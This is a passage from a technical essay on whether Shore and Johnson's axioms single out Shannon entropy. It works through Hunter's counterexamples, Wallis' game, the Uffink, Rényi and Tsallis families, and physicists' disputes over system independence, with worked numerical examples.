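The first comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Suppose we learn that the physical chance of a coin landing heads on its next toss is 2/3. This is stronger evidence that the coin didn't come from the US mint than merely seeing it land heads would be. Suppose we were 95 percent sure beforehand that the coin was a fair one from the mint, and thought that otherwise its chance of heads was 2/3. Our probability that it came from the mint, given that it lands heads, was then 93 percent. Learning that the chance of heads is 2/3 should reduce this conditional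 probability to zero. But if we treat the information as a constraint on the probability of heads, subset independence keeps it at 93 percent.

In the second case, someone must choose between two doors, with a tiger behind one and a princess behind the other. At first they think the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. Then they hear what may be growling behind door 1, and their probability that the tiger is there rises to 0.8. They are now much less likely to choose door 1, even if the tiger is behind door 2, because their choice depends on what they believe and not on where the tiger is. The axiom implies that the probability that they choose door 1, given the tiger's actual position, should stay the same.

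Hunter thought that defenders of MaxEnt could answer these cases, but he had no space to explain how. One answer is that the list of states is too short. If the states specify the kind of coin, then "the chance of heads is 2/3" is an event, and we can condition on it. The growling and the chooser's change of mind are also events. This answer saves the axiom but limits it to information that is evidence of nothing beyond the probabilities it fixes. That is awkward for Shore and Johnson, who describe information as facts about a true distribution, because the coin's physical chance of heads is such a fact and can be evidence about many other things.

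Hunter also objected, more generally, that someone who already accepts MaxEnt as the least biased way to draw inferences will accept the fourth axiom because MaxEnt satisfies it, but can't then use the axiom to argue for MaxEnt without arguing in a circle. The objection holds for anyone who has no other reason to accept the axiom, but not for someone who finds it plausible from examples like the quantity that runs from 1 to 6.

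### The axioms beside Wallis' game

*Causal versions of Maximum Entropy and Principle of Insufficient Reason* prefers Wallis' derivation to Shore and Johnson's axioms because Uffink charged that the axioms contain hidden assumptions. But most of the axioms have a counterpart in the rules of Wallis' game.

Equal boxes correspond to equal starting probabilities. Shore and Johnson acknowledged that MaxEnt contains an implicit uniform prior, and their theorem covers how to revise a starting distribution, not which one to choose. So it can't settle whether the three-value problem should have three boxes or four. Someone who starts with 1/3 for each value and then splits the value 2 into two versions must also split its 1/3 between them, and the answer stays at (0.195, 0.310, 0.495). Someone who starts with four equal boxes gives 2 a probability of 1/2 and gets (0.1225, 0.455, 0.4225). Both satisfy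 every axiom. Caticha likewise holds that the rules for processing information are objective but that assigning probabilities always involves some personal judgment.

The independent tosses in Wallis' derivation play the same role as Shore and Johnson's axiom of system independence. *Single Molecule Data Analysis* (2016) illustrates the axiom with the eye colour and handedness of kangaroos. Suppose a third of kangaroos have blue eyes, a third are left-handed, and we want to know how many are both. We play Wallis' game with nine units and four boxes, one for each combination, and keep only the results that put a total of three units in the two blue-eyed boxes and a total of three in the two left-handed boxes.

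| Units in the box for blue-eyed and left-handed | Multiplicity W | Share of accepted plays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,680 | 23.8% |
| 1 | 3,780 | 53.6% |
| 2 | 1,512 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 84 | 1.2% |

The most probable result puts one of the nine units in that box, and 1/9 is 1/3 times 1/3. The average number of units in that box is also exactly one.

The same thing happens in any table. Let r be a joint distribution with row totals u and column totals v. Because log(u_i v_j) is log u_i + log v_j, the sum Σ r_ij log(u_i v_j) depends only on the totals and equals −H(u) − H(v). Subtracting it from Σ r_ij log r_ij, which is −H(r), gives D(r‖uv), so

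H(r) = H(u) + H(v) − D(r‖uv)

The last term, which Shore identifies with the mutual information of the two systems, is zero only when every cell is the product of its row and column totals. So among all tables with given totals, the product has the greatest entropy. If we know only the mean of each system, the table with the greatest entropy is still a product, and we find it by maximising H(u) and H(v) separately, as system independence requires.

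The average result satisfies system independence exactly, for any number of units. Tossing a unit at a table of equal boxes is the same as choosing a row at random and then, independently, a column. Information about the rows rules out only sequences of rows, and likewise for the columns, so the two remain independent. With two copies of the three-value problem and ten units, the average probability that both values are 3 is 0.486 × 0.486, or 0.236. The most probable result can't match this, since with ten units every probability is a multiple of one tenth. System independence is therefore a reason to prefer the average when there are few units, a choice the rules of the game left open.

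System independence is also a reason to make the tosses independent. In the rival game, where every set of counts is equally probable, the four results in the kangaroo table each get a quarter of the accepted plays, so blue-eyed left-handers get an average of 1.5 of the nine units, or 1/6. Half of the blue-eyed kangaroos would then be left-handed, although only a third of all kangaroos are, and nothing we know links the two traits. This counts against the rival game only if we should assume there is no link when we have no information about one. Critics of the axiom question that assumption, so replacing the axiom with independent tosses doesn't avoid their objection.

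Subset independence also holds in the game. If 60 of 100 units land in a group of boxes, each arrangement within the group has the same chance as in a separate game with 60 units, wherever the other 40 land. The answer for the group therefore matches the one from the smaller problem, apart from differences that vanish as the number of units grows. Hunter's two cases are therefore just as much of a problem for the game, because units that land in the boxes for heads divide between mint and other coins in the same proportions, however many land there.

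Discarding sequences in the game corresponds to requiring that the new distribution satisfy the information completely. Both arguments treat "the mean is 2.3" as certain. The only way to express doubt about it in either argument is to loosen the constraint to a range, which moves both answers to the edge of the range nearest 2. Discarding in two stages leaves the same sequences as discarding once, which corresponds to transitivity.

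The uniqueness axiom has the weakest counterpart in Wallis' game, because the game doesn't produce a single answer until we choose to report the most probable result or the average, or let the number of units grow.

Wallis' game shows how much more probable the most likely distribution is than any other for a given number of units. Shore and Johnson's axioms determine only which distribution is best, not by how much, since any increasing function of entropy would pick the same one. The game also shows where entropy comes from, whereas in Shore and Johnson's proof the logarithm appears as the solution of an equation.

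Unlike Wallis' derivation, the axioms don't need imaginary units, a blindfolded friend or a limit, and they cover continuous quantities directly. They also support a more definite reply to people who prefer a different rule. Wallis' game can be rejected without further argument, but someone who uses least squares has to explain why A and C, with the same information, should disagree about the probability of two 3s.

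That reply depends on using the rule for more than one problem, though. Someone who faces the three-value problem once, and never combines it with another, can answer (0.183, 0.333, 0.483) without contradicting themselves. The conflict arises only if they apply the same rule to pairs of quantities and require that separate information about each quantity leave the pair unrelated. The axioms support (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) as the answer of a general policy for all such problems, but they are a much weaker argument for it when someone wants only a single guess.

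## Do the axioms single out Shannon entropy?

Rules based on other powers of the probabilities fail only one of Shore and Johnson's original axioms, system independence, so the case for Shannon entropy depends on that axiom. Karbelkar criticized it in 1986, and Uffink developed the criticism in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* They argued that consistency supports only a weaker version of the axiom, which allows a family of entropies.

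### Two versions of system independence

The axiom demands that treating two systems separately or jointly give the same answer, and we can read this demand in two ways. The weak demand covers only systems we know to be independent. For these, we need consider only distributions in which the probability of each pair of outcomes is a product, with one factor for each system. The best of these distributions should be the product of the answers we'd reach by treating the systems one at a time.

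Shore and Johnson's equation for the axiom is stricter. It applies when we have some information about each system and none about how they are related. Many joint distributions fit that information, including some in which the systems are closely linked, and the equation requires the rule to pick the one in which they are independent. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, call this strong system independence and treat it as an extra axiom. They point out that systems may be correlated even when we have no information about an interaction between them.

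Suppose two coins each land heads with probability 0.7. The probability of two heads can be anything from 0.4, if the coins never both land tails, to 0.7, if they always match. If we know the coins are independent, the ordinary rules of probability give 0.49, and we don't need entropy. The strong demand is that we also answer 0.49 when we know nothing about how the coins are related.

Jizba and Korbel blame an assumption in the original proof that goes beyond the axiom. That is a little unfair, because Shore and Johnson gave the equation as the formal version of the axiom, and their theorem does follow from it. The better objection is that leaving the relation between the coins open is not contradictory, so the equation needs a defence other than consistency.

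### The family that passes the weak demand

Let q be a positive number other than 1. (It has nothing to do with the starting distribution, for which earlier sections used the same letter.) Uffink's rules maximise

U_q(p) = (Σ p_i^q)^{1/(1−q)}

We can think of U_q as an effective number of outcomes. If n outcomes are equally probable, U_q is n for every q, and it is smaller for less even distributions. For the MaxEnt answer to the three-value problem, U_2 is 2.64. As q approaches 1, U_q approaches e^H, which is 2.80 here, so MaxEnt is the case q = 1. The logarithm of U_q is the Rényi entropy, so maximising either gives the same distribution. For q below 1 the rule amounts to maximising Σ p_i^q, and for q above 1 to minimising it. The case q = 2 is the least-squares rule.

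Let p be the distribution for one system and r the distribution for another. If the systems are independent, the pair has probabilities p_i r_j, and

Σ (p_i r_j)^q = (Σ p_i^q)(Σ r_j^q)

Information about the first system restricts only p, and information about the second restricts only r. Both factors are positive, so we maximize or minimize the product by doing the same to each factor. That is what we'd do if we treated the systems separately, so the rule satisfies the weak demand for every q.

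The weak demand does exclude some rules. One that minimises Σ (p_i² + p_i³) also gives even distributions lower scores, and in the three-value problem it gives the value 2 a probability of 0.345. Suppose we include a fair coin toss that we know is independent of the quantity. This halves the sum of squares but quarters the sum of cubes, so the cubes matter less and the probability becomes 0.341, even though the toss is irrelevant.

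The same reasoning excludes every rule outside the family. Suppose a rule maximises a sum Σ g(p_i), as the other axioms imply. For a single quantity with a known mean, the answer satisfies

g′(p_i) = α + λx_i

If we include an independent system with a known distribution r, the condition on p becomes

Σ_j r_j g′(p_i r_j) = α* + λ*x_i

These two conditions must always have the same solution, so the left side of the second must be a multiple of g′(p_i) plus a constant. This works if g′ is a power, because Σ_j r_j (p_i r_j)^{q−1} equals p_i^{q−1} times Σ r_j^q, or if g′ is the logarithm, because log(p_i r_j) splits into a sum. Karbelkar showed that powers work and conjectured that nothing else does. Caticha and Giffin (2006), in *Updating Probabilities*, proved the conjecture by turning the condition into a differential equation whose only solutions are powers and the logarithm. Their family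 includes rules with q ≤ 0, which break down when the information makes an outcome impossible, because every distribution that fits the information then has an infinitely bad score.

The table gives some of the family's answers for the three-value problem, and for the two coins when we don't include their independence as a constraint.

| q | Three-value problem | Coins: both heads, heads–tails, tails–heads, both tails | Chance of heads on one coin if the other lands heads |
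|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.200, 0.300, 0.500) | (0.504, 0.196, 0.196, 0.104) | 0.72 |
| 1 (MaxEnt) | (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) | (0.49, 0.21, 0.21, 0.09) | 0.70 |
| 2 | (0.183, 0.333, 0.483) | (0.45, 0.25, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.64 |
| 3 | (0.172, 0.355, 0.472) | (0.41, 0.29, 0.29, 0.01) | 0.59 |

If x is the probability that both coins land heads, the other three probabilities are 0.7 − x, 0.7 − x and x − 0.4. Maximizing the entropy at q = 2 means minimizing the sum of the four squares, which gives 8x = 3.6, so x = 0.45. Someone who adopts this distribution and then sees one coin land heads will lower their probability of heads on the other from 0.70 to 0.64. If they see tails, they will raise it to 0.83. With q below 1, seeing heads on one coin would instead raise the probability of heads on the other.

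The theorem shows only that the weak demand leaves q open. It supports q = 2 no more than q = 1, so using either value requires a further reason. Bashkirov, in *Renyi Thermostatistics and Self-Organization*, nevertheless presents the theorem as a quite conclusive foundation for Rényi entropy in physics.

The same freedom appears in Shannon's derivation. If the weights in the additivity condition can be something other than the probabilities p_i, such as p_i²/Σ p_k², the condition no longer singles out H. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (2019) matches the two sets of axioms and finds that both lead to the Uffink family once we loosen Shannon's condition in this way. Shore and Johnson's derivation, which was supposed to avoid additivity, therefore has the same weakness.

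### Negative probabilities and zeros

Jaynes had a more direct complaint about q = 2. In the three-value problem with mean m, minimising the sum of squares gives

p_1 = 1/3 − (m − 2)/2, p_2 = 1/3, p_3 = 1/3 + (m − 2)/2

If m is above 8/3, p_1 is negative. For a mean of 2.8, the formula gives (−0.067, 0.333, 0.733). In the textbook, Jaynes considered replacing the negative value with zero and adjusting the others, which here gives (0, 0.2, 0.8). But this makes the value 1 impossible, although a mean of 2.8 is compatible with an occasional 1. MaxEnt gives (0.026, 0.147, 0.826).

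The problem is worse with two systems. If each of two coins lands heads with probability 0.8, least squares gives (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) after the repair. It rules out two tails, though the only evidence is that each coin lands tails a fifth of the time.

Jaynes's complaint is a good reason to reject q = 2, and it applies to every q above 1, though with less force as q approaches 1. At q = 1.5 the value 1 gets zero probability only if the mean is 2.8 or more, and at q = 1.1 only if the mean is above about 2.999. The complaint doesn't apply to q between 0 and 1, because those rules, like MaxEnt, give every outcome some probability unless the information excludes it.

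### One value of q for every system?

Caticha and Giffin accepted that the weak demand is more convincing and tried to recover Shannon entropy from it. Their earlier axiom required the rule to preserve a belief that systems are independent. Their new axiom applies to systems known to be independent, so they impose independence as a constraint. This leads to the family above. They then argued that q can't differ from one system to another.

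Suppose inferences about a system on Earth need q = 1, while inferences about a system in a distant galaxy need q = 2. The two systems are independent, so joint and separate treatment must agree. Treating them jointly with a single q gives the same result as treating each separately with that q, so it can't reproduce q = 1 for one and q = 2 for the other. The two values must therefore be equal. Any other system on Earth is also independent of the one in the distant galaxy and must share its value, so all systems have the same q.

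The argument assumes that a single entropy ranks the distributions for every system, including combined ones. Someone could instead use q = 1 on Earth and q = 2 for the galaxy, and multiply the two answers to get the probabilities of pairs. They would never get conflicting results, but they would need to know which system is which before starting, and it's fair to ask why the rules of inference should depend on that. Caticha and Giffin say they are looking for a universally applicable method. Given that aim, the argument succeeds, but it doesn't show that someone without the aim is inconsistent.

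That still leaves the question of which value of q is universal. Caticha and Giffin chose q = 1 because physicists have used it successfully for every system in or near thermal equilibrium. But in those cases the entropy counts physical arrangements of particles, and it isn't obvious why success there should settle what to believe about a quantity that is 1, 2 or 3. Jizba and Korbel report that physicists have also fitted some data from particle collisions with values of q from 1.05 to 1.10, and by the same standard those fits would count against a universal value of 1.

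A defender can appeal to the law of large numbers instead. Suppose we have many independent copies of our quantity, each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and we learn that their average is 2.3. The ordinary rules of probability then imply that almost certainly about 31 percent of the copies are 2s, as we saw with the concentration theorem. A rule with q = 2 would predict 33 percent, which conflicts with probability theory. So if the same q must be used for every problem, it has to be 1.

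This argument is better than the one from physics, but it assumes that the copies are independent and that each value has a known probability of 1/3, like the tosses in Wallis' game. So the law of large numbers determines q only for people who already accept the premises of the counting argument, which the axioms were supposed to replace.

### Irrelevant information

Paris and Alena Vencovská reached MaxEnt from a different list of principles. They represent a person's knowledge as a set of linear conditions on probabilities, and call any method that turns such knowledge into a single distribution an "inference process". Landes (2015), in *Maximum Entropy and Inductive Logic I*, gives the example of a doctor who has to decide what to believe about a patient with migraines from imperfect information. Paris and Vencovská (1990), in *A note on the inevitability of maximum entropy*, argued that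 MaxEnt is the only inference process that respects common sense.

One of their principles, which matters especially here, is that information about an unrelated subject should make no difference to the answer. Suppose we know the mean of one quantity and infer its distribution. If we then learn the mean of a second quantity, with nothing to link the two, the first distribution should not change. The principle concerns only the probabilities for each quantity on its own, not whether the quantities are independent.

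MaxEnt satisfies the principle, because its joint answer is the product of the two separate ones. Every other member of the Uffink family (q ≠ 1) violates it in some problem with two unrelated quantities. With q = 3, someone who knows only that a quantity has a mean of 2.3 gets (0.172, 0.355, 0.472). If they also learn that an unrelated quantity has a mean of 2.3, and apply the rule to all nine pairs, their distribution for the first quantity becomes (0.179, 0.342, 0.479). With q = 2 the distribution doesn't change in that example, but if both means are 2.4 it changes from (0.133, 0.333, 0.533) to (0.14, 0.32, 0.54), because the formula gives a pair of 1s a negative probability, which the rule has to replace with zero.

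This is a serious difficulty for the claim that the whole family satisfies the original axiom. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* explains system independence in much the same way as Paris and Vencovská's principle. If we infer a joint distribution and read off the distribution for each system, we should get the same results as from separate inferences. The paper attributes to Uffink the result that every q above 0 satisfies this requirement, but only q = 1 always does. Uffink's result holds for the weak demand, where we restrict the search to independent distributions from the start.

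Jizba and Korbel's proof has a similar gap. They say it doesn't assume the joint distribution is a product, but at one step they set U_q for the pair equal to the product of U_q for the two systems, and for most values of q this is generally true only if the systems are independent. They also give a formula for the joint answer in terms of the separate ones. For the two coins at q = 2, it gives each coin a probability of heads of about 0.74, but the given information is that the probability is 0.7.

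A critic can still reject the principle of irrelevant information. If two dice come from the same factory, learning that one averages 4.5 is a reason to suspect that the other is loaded too. In Paris and Vencovská's setting, however, the stated conditions are supposed to be everything the person knows, so they must include any knowledge of the factory. The principle then seems hard to deny, and it supports Shannon entropy without requiring independence in advance.

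### Is independence a fair default?

MaxEnt makes two systems independent whenever our information concerns them separately. Jizba and Korbel are right that this goes beyond the information, but their objection doesn't support another value of q. With least squares, someone who knows nothing about how the coins are related concludes that heads on one makes heads on the other less likely, by a definite amount. If independence is an unsupported assumption, this is a worse one. The objection supports only the conclusion that the probability of two heads lies between 0.4 and 0.7.

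Physicists have argued for over a decade about whether the axioms single out Shannon entropy. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* recounts an objection by Steve Pressé and colleagues that nonadditive entropies introduce biases the data don't warrant. An entropy is nonadditive if the entropy of two independent systems isn't the sum of their entropies. Constantino Tsallis, who had based a version of statistical physics on one such entropy, doubted that the group's reading of the axioms suits strongly correlated systems. *Generalized Maximum Entropy* likewise advises abandoning the Shannon form when strong system independence fails.

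Even when we know that two systems are correlated, changing q is a clumsy way to express it. For the two coins, values of q above 0 can produce any probability of two heads from 0.4 to about 0.514. If we know that the coins nearly always match, the probability of two heads is close to 0.7, and no q above 0 gives a value near that. Adding the correlation as a constraint would be simpler.

A person can also put a link into the starting distribution. The coins are independent in the MaxEnt answer partly because they are already independent in the starting distribution, which gives all four pairs equal probability. Someone who suspects that the coins tend to match might instead start with (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3). If they then learn that each coin lands heads with probability 0.7, minimising relative entropy gives (0.527, 0.173, 0.173, 0.127). The odds of heads on one coin are 2.25 times as high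 when the other lands heads as when it lands tails, both before and after the update. Information about each coin separately never changes this ratio, so the update neither creates nor removes a link.

This is a reasonable defence of the strong demand as a principle for revising beliefs. *Maximum Entropy* (2009), Giffin's longer account of the argument, describes the axioms as instructions about what not to update. If you thought two systems were unrelated, and have since learned nothing about a relation between them, you have no reason to start believing in one. The ratio of odds is only one of several measures of association, and another rule might preserve a different one. The choice of measure matters only if the starting distribution already contains a link, because all reasonable measures agree on what it means to have no association.

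The defence doesn't help a person who has no starting beliefs. Giving equal probabilities to all pairs is again the principle of indifference, and it can err in a predictable direction. Suppose one coin is tossed twice, and it is equally likely to be fair or to land heads 90 percent of the time. Each toss has a 0.7 chance of heads, so independence would give two heads a probability of 0.49. The actual probability is 0.53, because a first head makes a second more likely. If two tosses come from the same coin and we are unsure of its bias, two heads are always more probable than independence implies. So when systems might share a cause, independence isn't a neutral midpoint between positive and negative correlation.

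For two coins the mistake is small, but it grows with the number of systems. Suppose we know only that each of 1,000 coins lands heads with probability 0.7. MaxEnt treats the coins as independent, so the chance of fewer than 600 heads is about one in 10¹¹. But the same information is compatible with a hidden common cause that has a 70 percent chance of making all the coins land heads and otherwise makes them all land tails. The chance of fewer than 600 heads is then 30 percent. A defender can correctly reply that anyone who suspects a common cause should include it, but with a thousand systems the answer then depends mostly on how thoroughly we have thought about what they might have in common.

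## Is it ever right to maximise a different entropy?

Many physicists had a practical reason to care about Uffink's result because they already used other entropies. They study systems whose parts interact strongly over long distances, and quantities that take extreme values far more often than an exponential distribution allows.

### What physicists wanted from other entropies

The two best-known alternatives are named after the mathematician Alfréd Rényi and after Tsallis:

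Rényi entropy: R_q = log(Σ p_i^q) / (1 − q)

Tsallis entropy: S_q = (Σ p_i^q − 1) / (1 − q)

The Rényi and Tsallis entropies both become Shannon entropy as q approaches 1. Both increase with U_q, so for a given q and given constraints, maximising either one gives the same distribution. For independent systems A and B, the Rényi entropies add, but the Tsallis entropy of the pair is S_q(A) + S_q(B) + (1 − q)S_q(A)S_q(B).

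One attraction is that the probability of large values can fall more slowly than it does under MaxEnt. If a quantity has no upper limit and we know its mean, MaxEnt gives an exponential distribution. With q below 1, the probability of a large value x instead falls roughly as x^{−1/(1−q)}. At q = 0.9, doubling any large value divides its probability by about 1,000, whereas with an exponential the factor grows as the value does.

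The other attraction of Tsallis entropy is how it grows with the size of a system. In thermodynamics, doubling a system normally doubles its entropy. About 7.5 million chains of 100 binary digits have exactly four places where neighbouring digits differ, and about 127 million chains of 200 digits do. If the allowed chains are equally probable, doubling the length raises Shannon entropy only from 15.8 to 18.7. Tsallis entropy with q = 3/4 rises from 206 to 420, so it roughly doubles, as in thermodynamics.

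### Correlations that no one reported

Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), in *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, objected to using nonadditive entropies for inference. Suppose a rule maximises Σ f(p_ij) over pairs of outcomes from two systems, and we know one average for each system. At the maximum, f′(p_ij) must equal a constant plus a term for each system's outcome. As in Shore and Johnson's proof, the joint distribution is always the product u_i v_j of the systems' separate distributions only if f′ is a logarithm, which gives Shannon entropy.

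With Tsallis entropy, f′ is a power of p, so p_ij^{q−1} must be a sum of one term for each system. A product of two uneven distributions doesn't have that form, so maximising Tsallis entropy makes the systems correlated even though no data link them. Rényi entropy gives the same result, although it is additive.

Pressé and colleagues also gave an explicit formula for the joint distribution, in which p_ij^{q−1} is proportional to u_i^{q−1} + v_j^{q−1} − 1. The formula isn't quite right. For two coins that are each known to land heads with probability 0.7, it gives each a probability of 0.712 at q = 1.1. The exact maximum is (0.487, 0.213, 0.213, 0.087), compared with (0.49, 0.21, 0.21, 0.09) for independent coins. So the spurious correlation exists, but it is small when q is near 1.

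They also questioned the usual practice of fitting q to data. Someone who has enough data to fit q may already know the whole distribution, and then has little need for a rule that fills in missing information. They would express a system's heavy-tailed distribution or linked parts through the constraints or the starting distribution.

Tsallis replied in 2015 with a paper on the "conceptual inadequacy" of the Shore and Johnson axioms for wide classes of complex systems. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* recounts how Pressé's group then defended its reading of system independence. The two positions are compatible, because a product distribution will probably describe a system badly if its parts interact strongly, but Pressé's argument is about someone who has no information about any interaction.

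### Two quantum bits and many protons

Jizba and Korbel count Tsallis among those who thought the axioms allow only Shannon entropy. They side with Uffink instead, and give two physical examples in which they think another value of q works better.

The first involves a pair of quantum bits. Such a pair is entangled if we can't describe it as a mixture of cases in which each bit has a state of its own. Physicists often describe pairs using four joint states called Bell states. Suppose a measurable quantity is 1 in one of these states, 0 in two others and −1 in the last, and we know only its mean b. This is the three-value problem with two boxes for the middle value. At b = 0.3, MaxEnt gives the states probabilities 0.4225, 0.2275, 0.2275 and 0.1225, the same as for a mean of 2.3 in that problem.

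A mixture of Bell states is entangled only if one of them has a probability above 1/2. The table shows the case b = 0.45.

| Distribution over the four Bell states | Entangled? |
|---|---|
| MaxEnt: (0.526, 0.199, 0.199, 0.076) | Yes |
| Least squares, q = 2: (0.475, 0.250, 0.250, 0.025) | No |
| Another mixture that fits: (0.450, 0.275, 0.275, 0) | No |
| MaxEnt among mixtures without entanglement: (0.500, 0.225, 0.225, 0.050) | No |

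Jizba and Korbel argue that a sound rule shouldn't infer entanglement when the data can be explained without it, since someone might try to use the entanglement for communication and find that it isn't there. Rules with q ≥ 2 avoid this mistake. Above b = 0.5, every state that fits the data is entangled, so inferring entanglement there is correct.

This is a reasonable worry, but it doesn't count against Shore and Johnson's strong reading of system independence. That axiom concerns separate information about each system, but here the known quantity belongs to the pair. Someone who wants to assume entanglement only when the data require it can impose that as a condition and keep Shannon entropy, as in the last row of the table. Least squares gets the desired result less directly, and at b = 0.5 it rules out the fourth state.

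The other example comes from particle accelerators, where protons colliding at very high energies produce many particles whose momentum at right angles to the beam has a heavy-tailed distribution. The fits mentioned earlier, with q from 1.05 to 1.10, use a convention in which heavy tails have q above 1. With an ordinary mean as the constraint, the same curves correspond to values from 0.90 to 0.95 in Uffink's family.

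Jizba and Korbel's own explanation suggests that we don't need a new rule of inference here. They treat one particle as if it were in contact with a heat bath formed by the others, whose temperature varies from collision to collision. At a fixed temperature, the weight of energy E is the ordinary factor e^{−βE}, where β is the inverse temperature. If β varies according to a gamma distribution with mean β̄, and its variance is q − 1 times β̄², then averaging over collisions gives exactly

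[1 + (q − 1)β̄E]^{−1/(q−1)}

At q = 1.1, β varies by about 32 percent around its mean, and a particle with β̄E = 20 has about 8,000 times the weight it would have at a fixed temperature. The heavy tail follows from ordinary probability theory, and q measures how much the temperature varies.

### Does Rényi entropy break the axioms?

Oikonomou and Bagci (2018), in *Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data*, claimed that Rényi entropy violates subset independence as well as system independence. They took the difference between the entropy's derivatives with respect to the probabilities of two states, and checked whether it changes when the probability of a third state changes. It does for Rényi entropy, because each derivative contains the factor 1/Σ p_i^q, but not for Tsallis entropy. They therefore judged the two entropies differently, although maximising either one gives the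 same distributions.

Jizba and Korbel (2019), in *Comment on "Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data"*, answered that the extra factor only rescales the Lagrange multipliers and leaves the chosen distribution unchanged. Oikonomou and Bagci (2019), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Rényi entropy yields artificial biases'"*, maintained that the axioms apply to a function before anyone maximises it.

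Jizba and Korbel are right about this, because Shore and Johnson's axioms apply only to the distribution that a procedure picks. e^H would also fail the derivative test, which H passes, even though maximising either one is MaxEnt.

The reply included a numerical example with q = 0.55, in which separate answers for two parts of a range don't combine into the answer for the whole. But Oikonomou and Bagci kept the Lagrange multiplier the same in all three problems, whereas the axiom applies when the information is the same. Suppose a quantity takes whole-number values from 1 to 6 and has a mean of 4. With q = 2 (least squares), the probabilities rise from 0.095 to 0.238 in steps of 0.029. Given that the value is 3 or less, they are (0.256, 0.333, 0.410), with a mean of 2.154. Least squares gives the same three probabilities if we start with only the values 1, 2 and 3 and a mean of 2.154, although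 the steps are now 0.077 and the multiplier has therefore changed. Under MaxEnt the multiplier would stay the same, but the axiom doesn't require that.

They also argued that only a product distribution always preserves the known average of each system. The two-coin example disproves this, since the distribution it gives at q = 2 is not a product but still gives each coin a 0.7 chance of heads.

The exchange reflects a real concern about thermodynamics. Physicists interpret the Lagrange multiplier for energy as an inverse temperature, so Rényi and Tsallis entropies can assign different temperatures to the same distribution. This matters for a theory of heat, but not if only the probabilities are needed.

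### Learning q from the data

None of this determines which q to use. Somazzi and Garlaschelli proposed an extra axiom for whole families of entropies in *Learn your entropy from informative data* (2023, published in *Physical Review Research* in 2025). The entropy of a uniform distribution should not depend on q, because a distribution that contains no information shouldn't favour one value of q over another.

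For three equally probable outcomes, Tsallis entropy is 1.464 at q = 0.5, 1.099 at q = 1 and 0.667 at q = 2. Rényi entropy is log 3, or 1.099, at all three values of q. Among the functions of U_q that include Shannon entropy as a special case, only Rényi entropy satisfies the axiom.

The axiom doesn't change the answer for any fixed q, since maximising Rényi or Tsallis entropy gives the same distribution, but it matters when we compare values of q. Somazzi and Garlaschelli choose the q that makes the observed data most probable. With Rényi entropy, the maximised log-likelihood is always minus the Shannon entropy of the fitted distribution, so ranking values of q by likelihood can agree with ranking them by entropy.

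To get this agreement, they weight each outcome in the mean by p_i^q / Σ p_k^q instead of p_i. They concede that critics have long questioned this constraint because it has no direct interpretation in terms of data. Jizba and Korbel point out that Shore and Johnson's axioms apply only to ordinary expected values, so extending them to such averages is an open problem.

The method is a sensible way to fit a flexible family of curves to a sample. It doesn't help with the three-value problem, where we know a mean but have no sample to learn q from.

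### A guide to leaving Shannon entropy

In October 2025, *Generalized Maximum Entropy* advised users to find out how the number of possible configurations grows with the size of the system. It recommended keeping Shannon entropy if the growth is exponential, and otherwise using the Uffink family with q estimated from data.

In the guide's example of a chain with a fixed number of changes, the number of possible chains grows far more slowly than exponentially with length. This alone doesn't favour any q, because if we know only which chains are allowed, every rule in the family gives each of them the same probability. The guide's numerical test used chains of 100 digits with four changes and estimated q at about 1.82. But the 1,000 values used for the estimate came from a power-law distribution, so the test shows that the method can detect a heavy tail in data, not that slow growth produces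 one.

Somazzi, who co-wrote the guide, had already given a counterexample with Garlaschelli. The number of possible networks on n points is 2^{n(n−1)/2}, which grows faster than exponentially, yet they consider Shannon entropy appropriate for random networks. They concluded that unusual growth should be accounted for by the choice of constraint, not the choice of entropy.

Another of the guide's applications is to two countries separated by a trade barrier. We know average production and consumption in each country but nothing about how the two economies are related. MaxEnt treats them as independent, although a pandemic or a shortage of resources could affect both. The guide recommends a generalised entropy because it allows for hidden correlations.

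But as the two coins showed, a generalised entropy introduces a particular correlation that depends on q and the separate averages, and neither of these describes pandemics or shared resources. Someone who expects a shared shock to push both economies the same way would have to choose q to get that result, when they could state the expected link directly.

### Ignorance and known correlation

Much of this dispute confuses two questions. One is what someone should believe if they know nothing about how two systems are related. The other is which formula describes systems that we know to be correlated.

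On the first question, the case for using a q other than 1 is weak. Someone who refuses to assume independence has a reason to give a range of probabilities, but no reason to adopt the correlation that some value of q happens to produce.

A different entropy can be right if it comes from knowledge of the system. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, published in June 2026, gives several examples. In one, a ball starts on a random step of a three-step staircase, jumps to a random lower step until it reaches the bottom, and then starts again. In the long run, it makes 6/11 of its visits to the bottom step, 3/11 to the middle one and 2/11 to the top one. These proportions maximise a function that we can derive from the number of possible paths and their probabilities. The function is neither Shannon's entropy nor a member of Uffink's family, because it treats the bottom step differently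 from the others. We therefore have to know how a system's correlation arises before we choose an entropy, and knowing only that the system is correlated is not a reason to pick some q.

The review's author, Korbel, had defended the Uffink family with Jizba. In the review, Korbel concludes that the shape of an observed distribution shouldn't determine the choice of entropy by itself, because different entropies, constraints or physical mechanisms can produce the same curve. Where possible, the choice should rest on the system's dynamics, its constraints or a count of its configurations.

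### Adding the correlation as a constraint

If we know the strength of a correlation, ordinary MaxEnt can usually include it. Take two quantities that can each be 1, 2 or 3 and each have a mean of 2.3. Without further information, MaxEnt gives a probability of 0.245 that both are 3, and 0.379 that they are equal. Now suppose we learn that they are equal with probability 0.6. This is an expected value like any other, the average of a quantity that is 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The new solution is

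p_ij ∝ e^{λ(i + j)} · k^{[i = j]}

where the last factor is k for matching pairs and 1 for the rest. Solving for λ and k gives this joint distribution.

| | Second is 1 | Second is 2 | Second is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First is 1 | 0.087 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| First is 2 | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.090 |
| First is 3 | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.342 |

The probability of two 3s rises to 0.342. The distribution for each quantity alone shifts slightly, from (0.195, 0.310, 0.495) to (0.196, 0.308, 0.496). The match rate, which someone could measure, determines the strength of the link.

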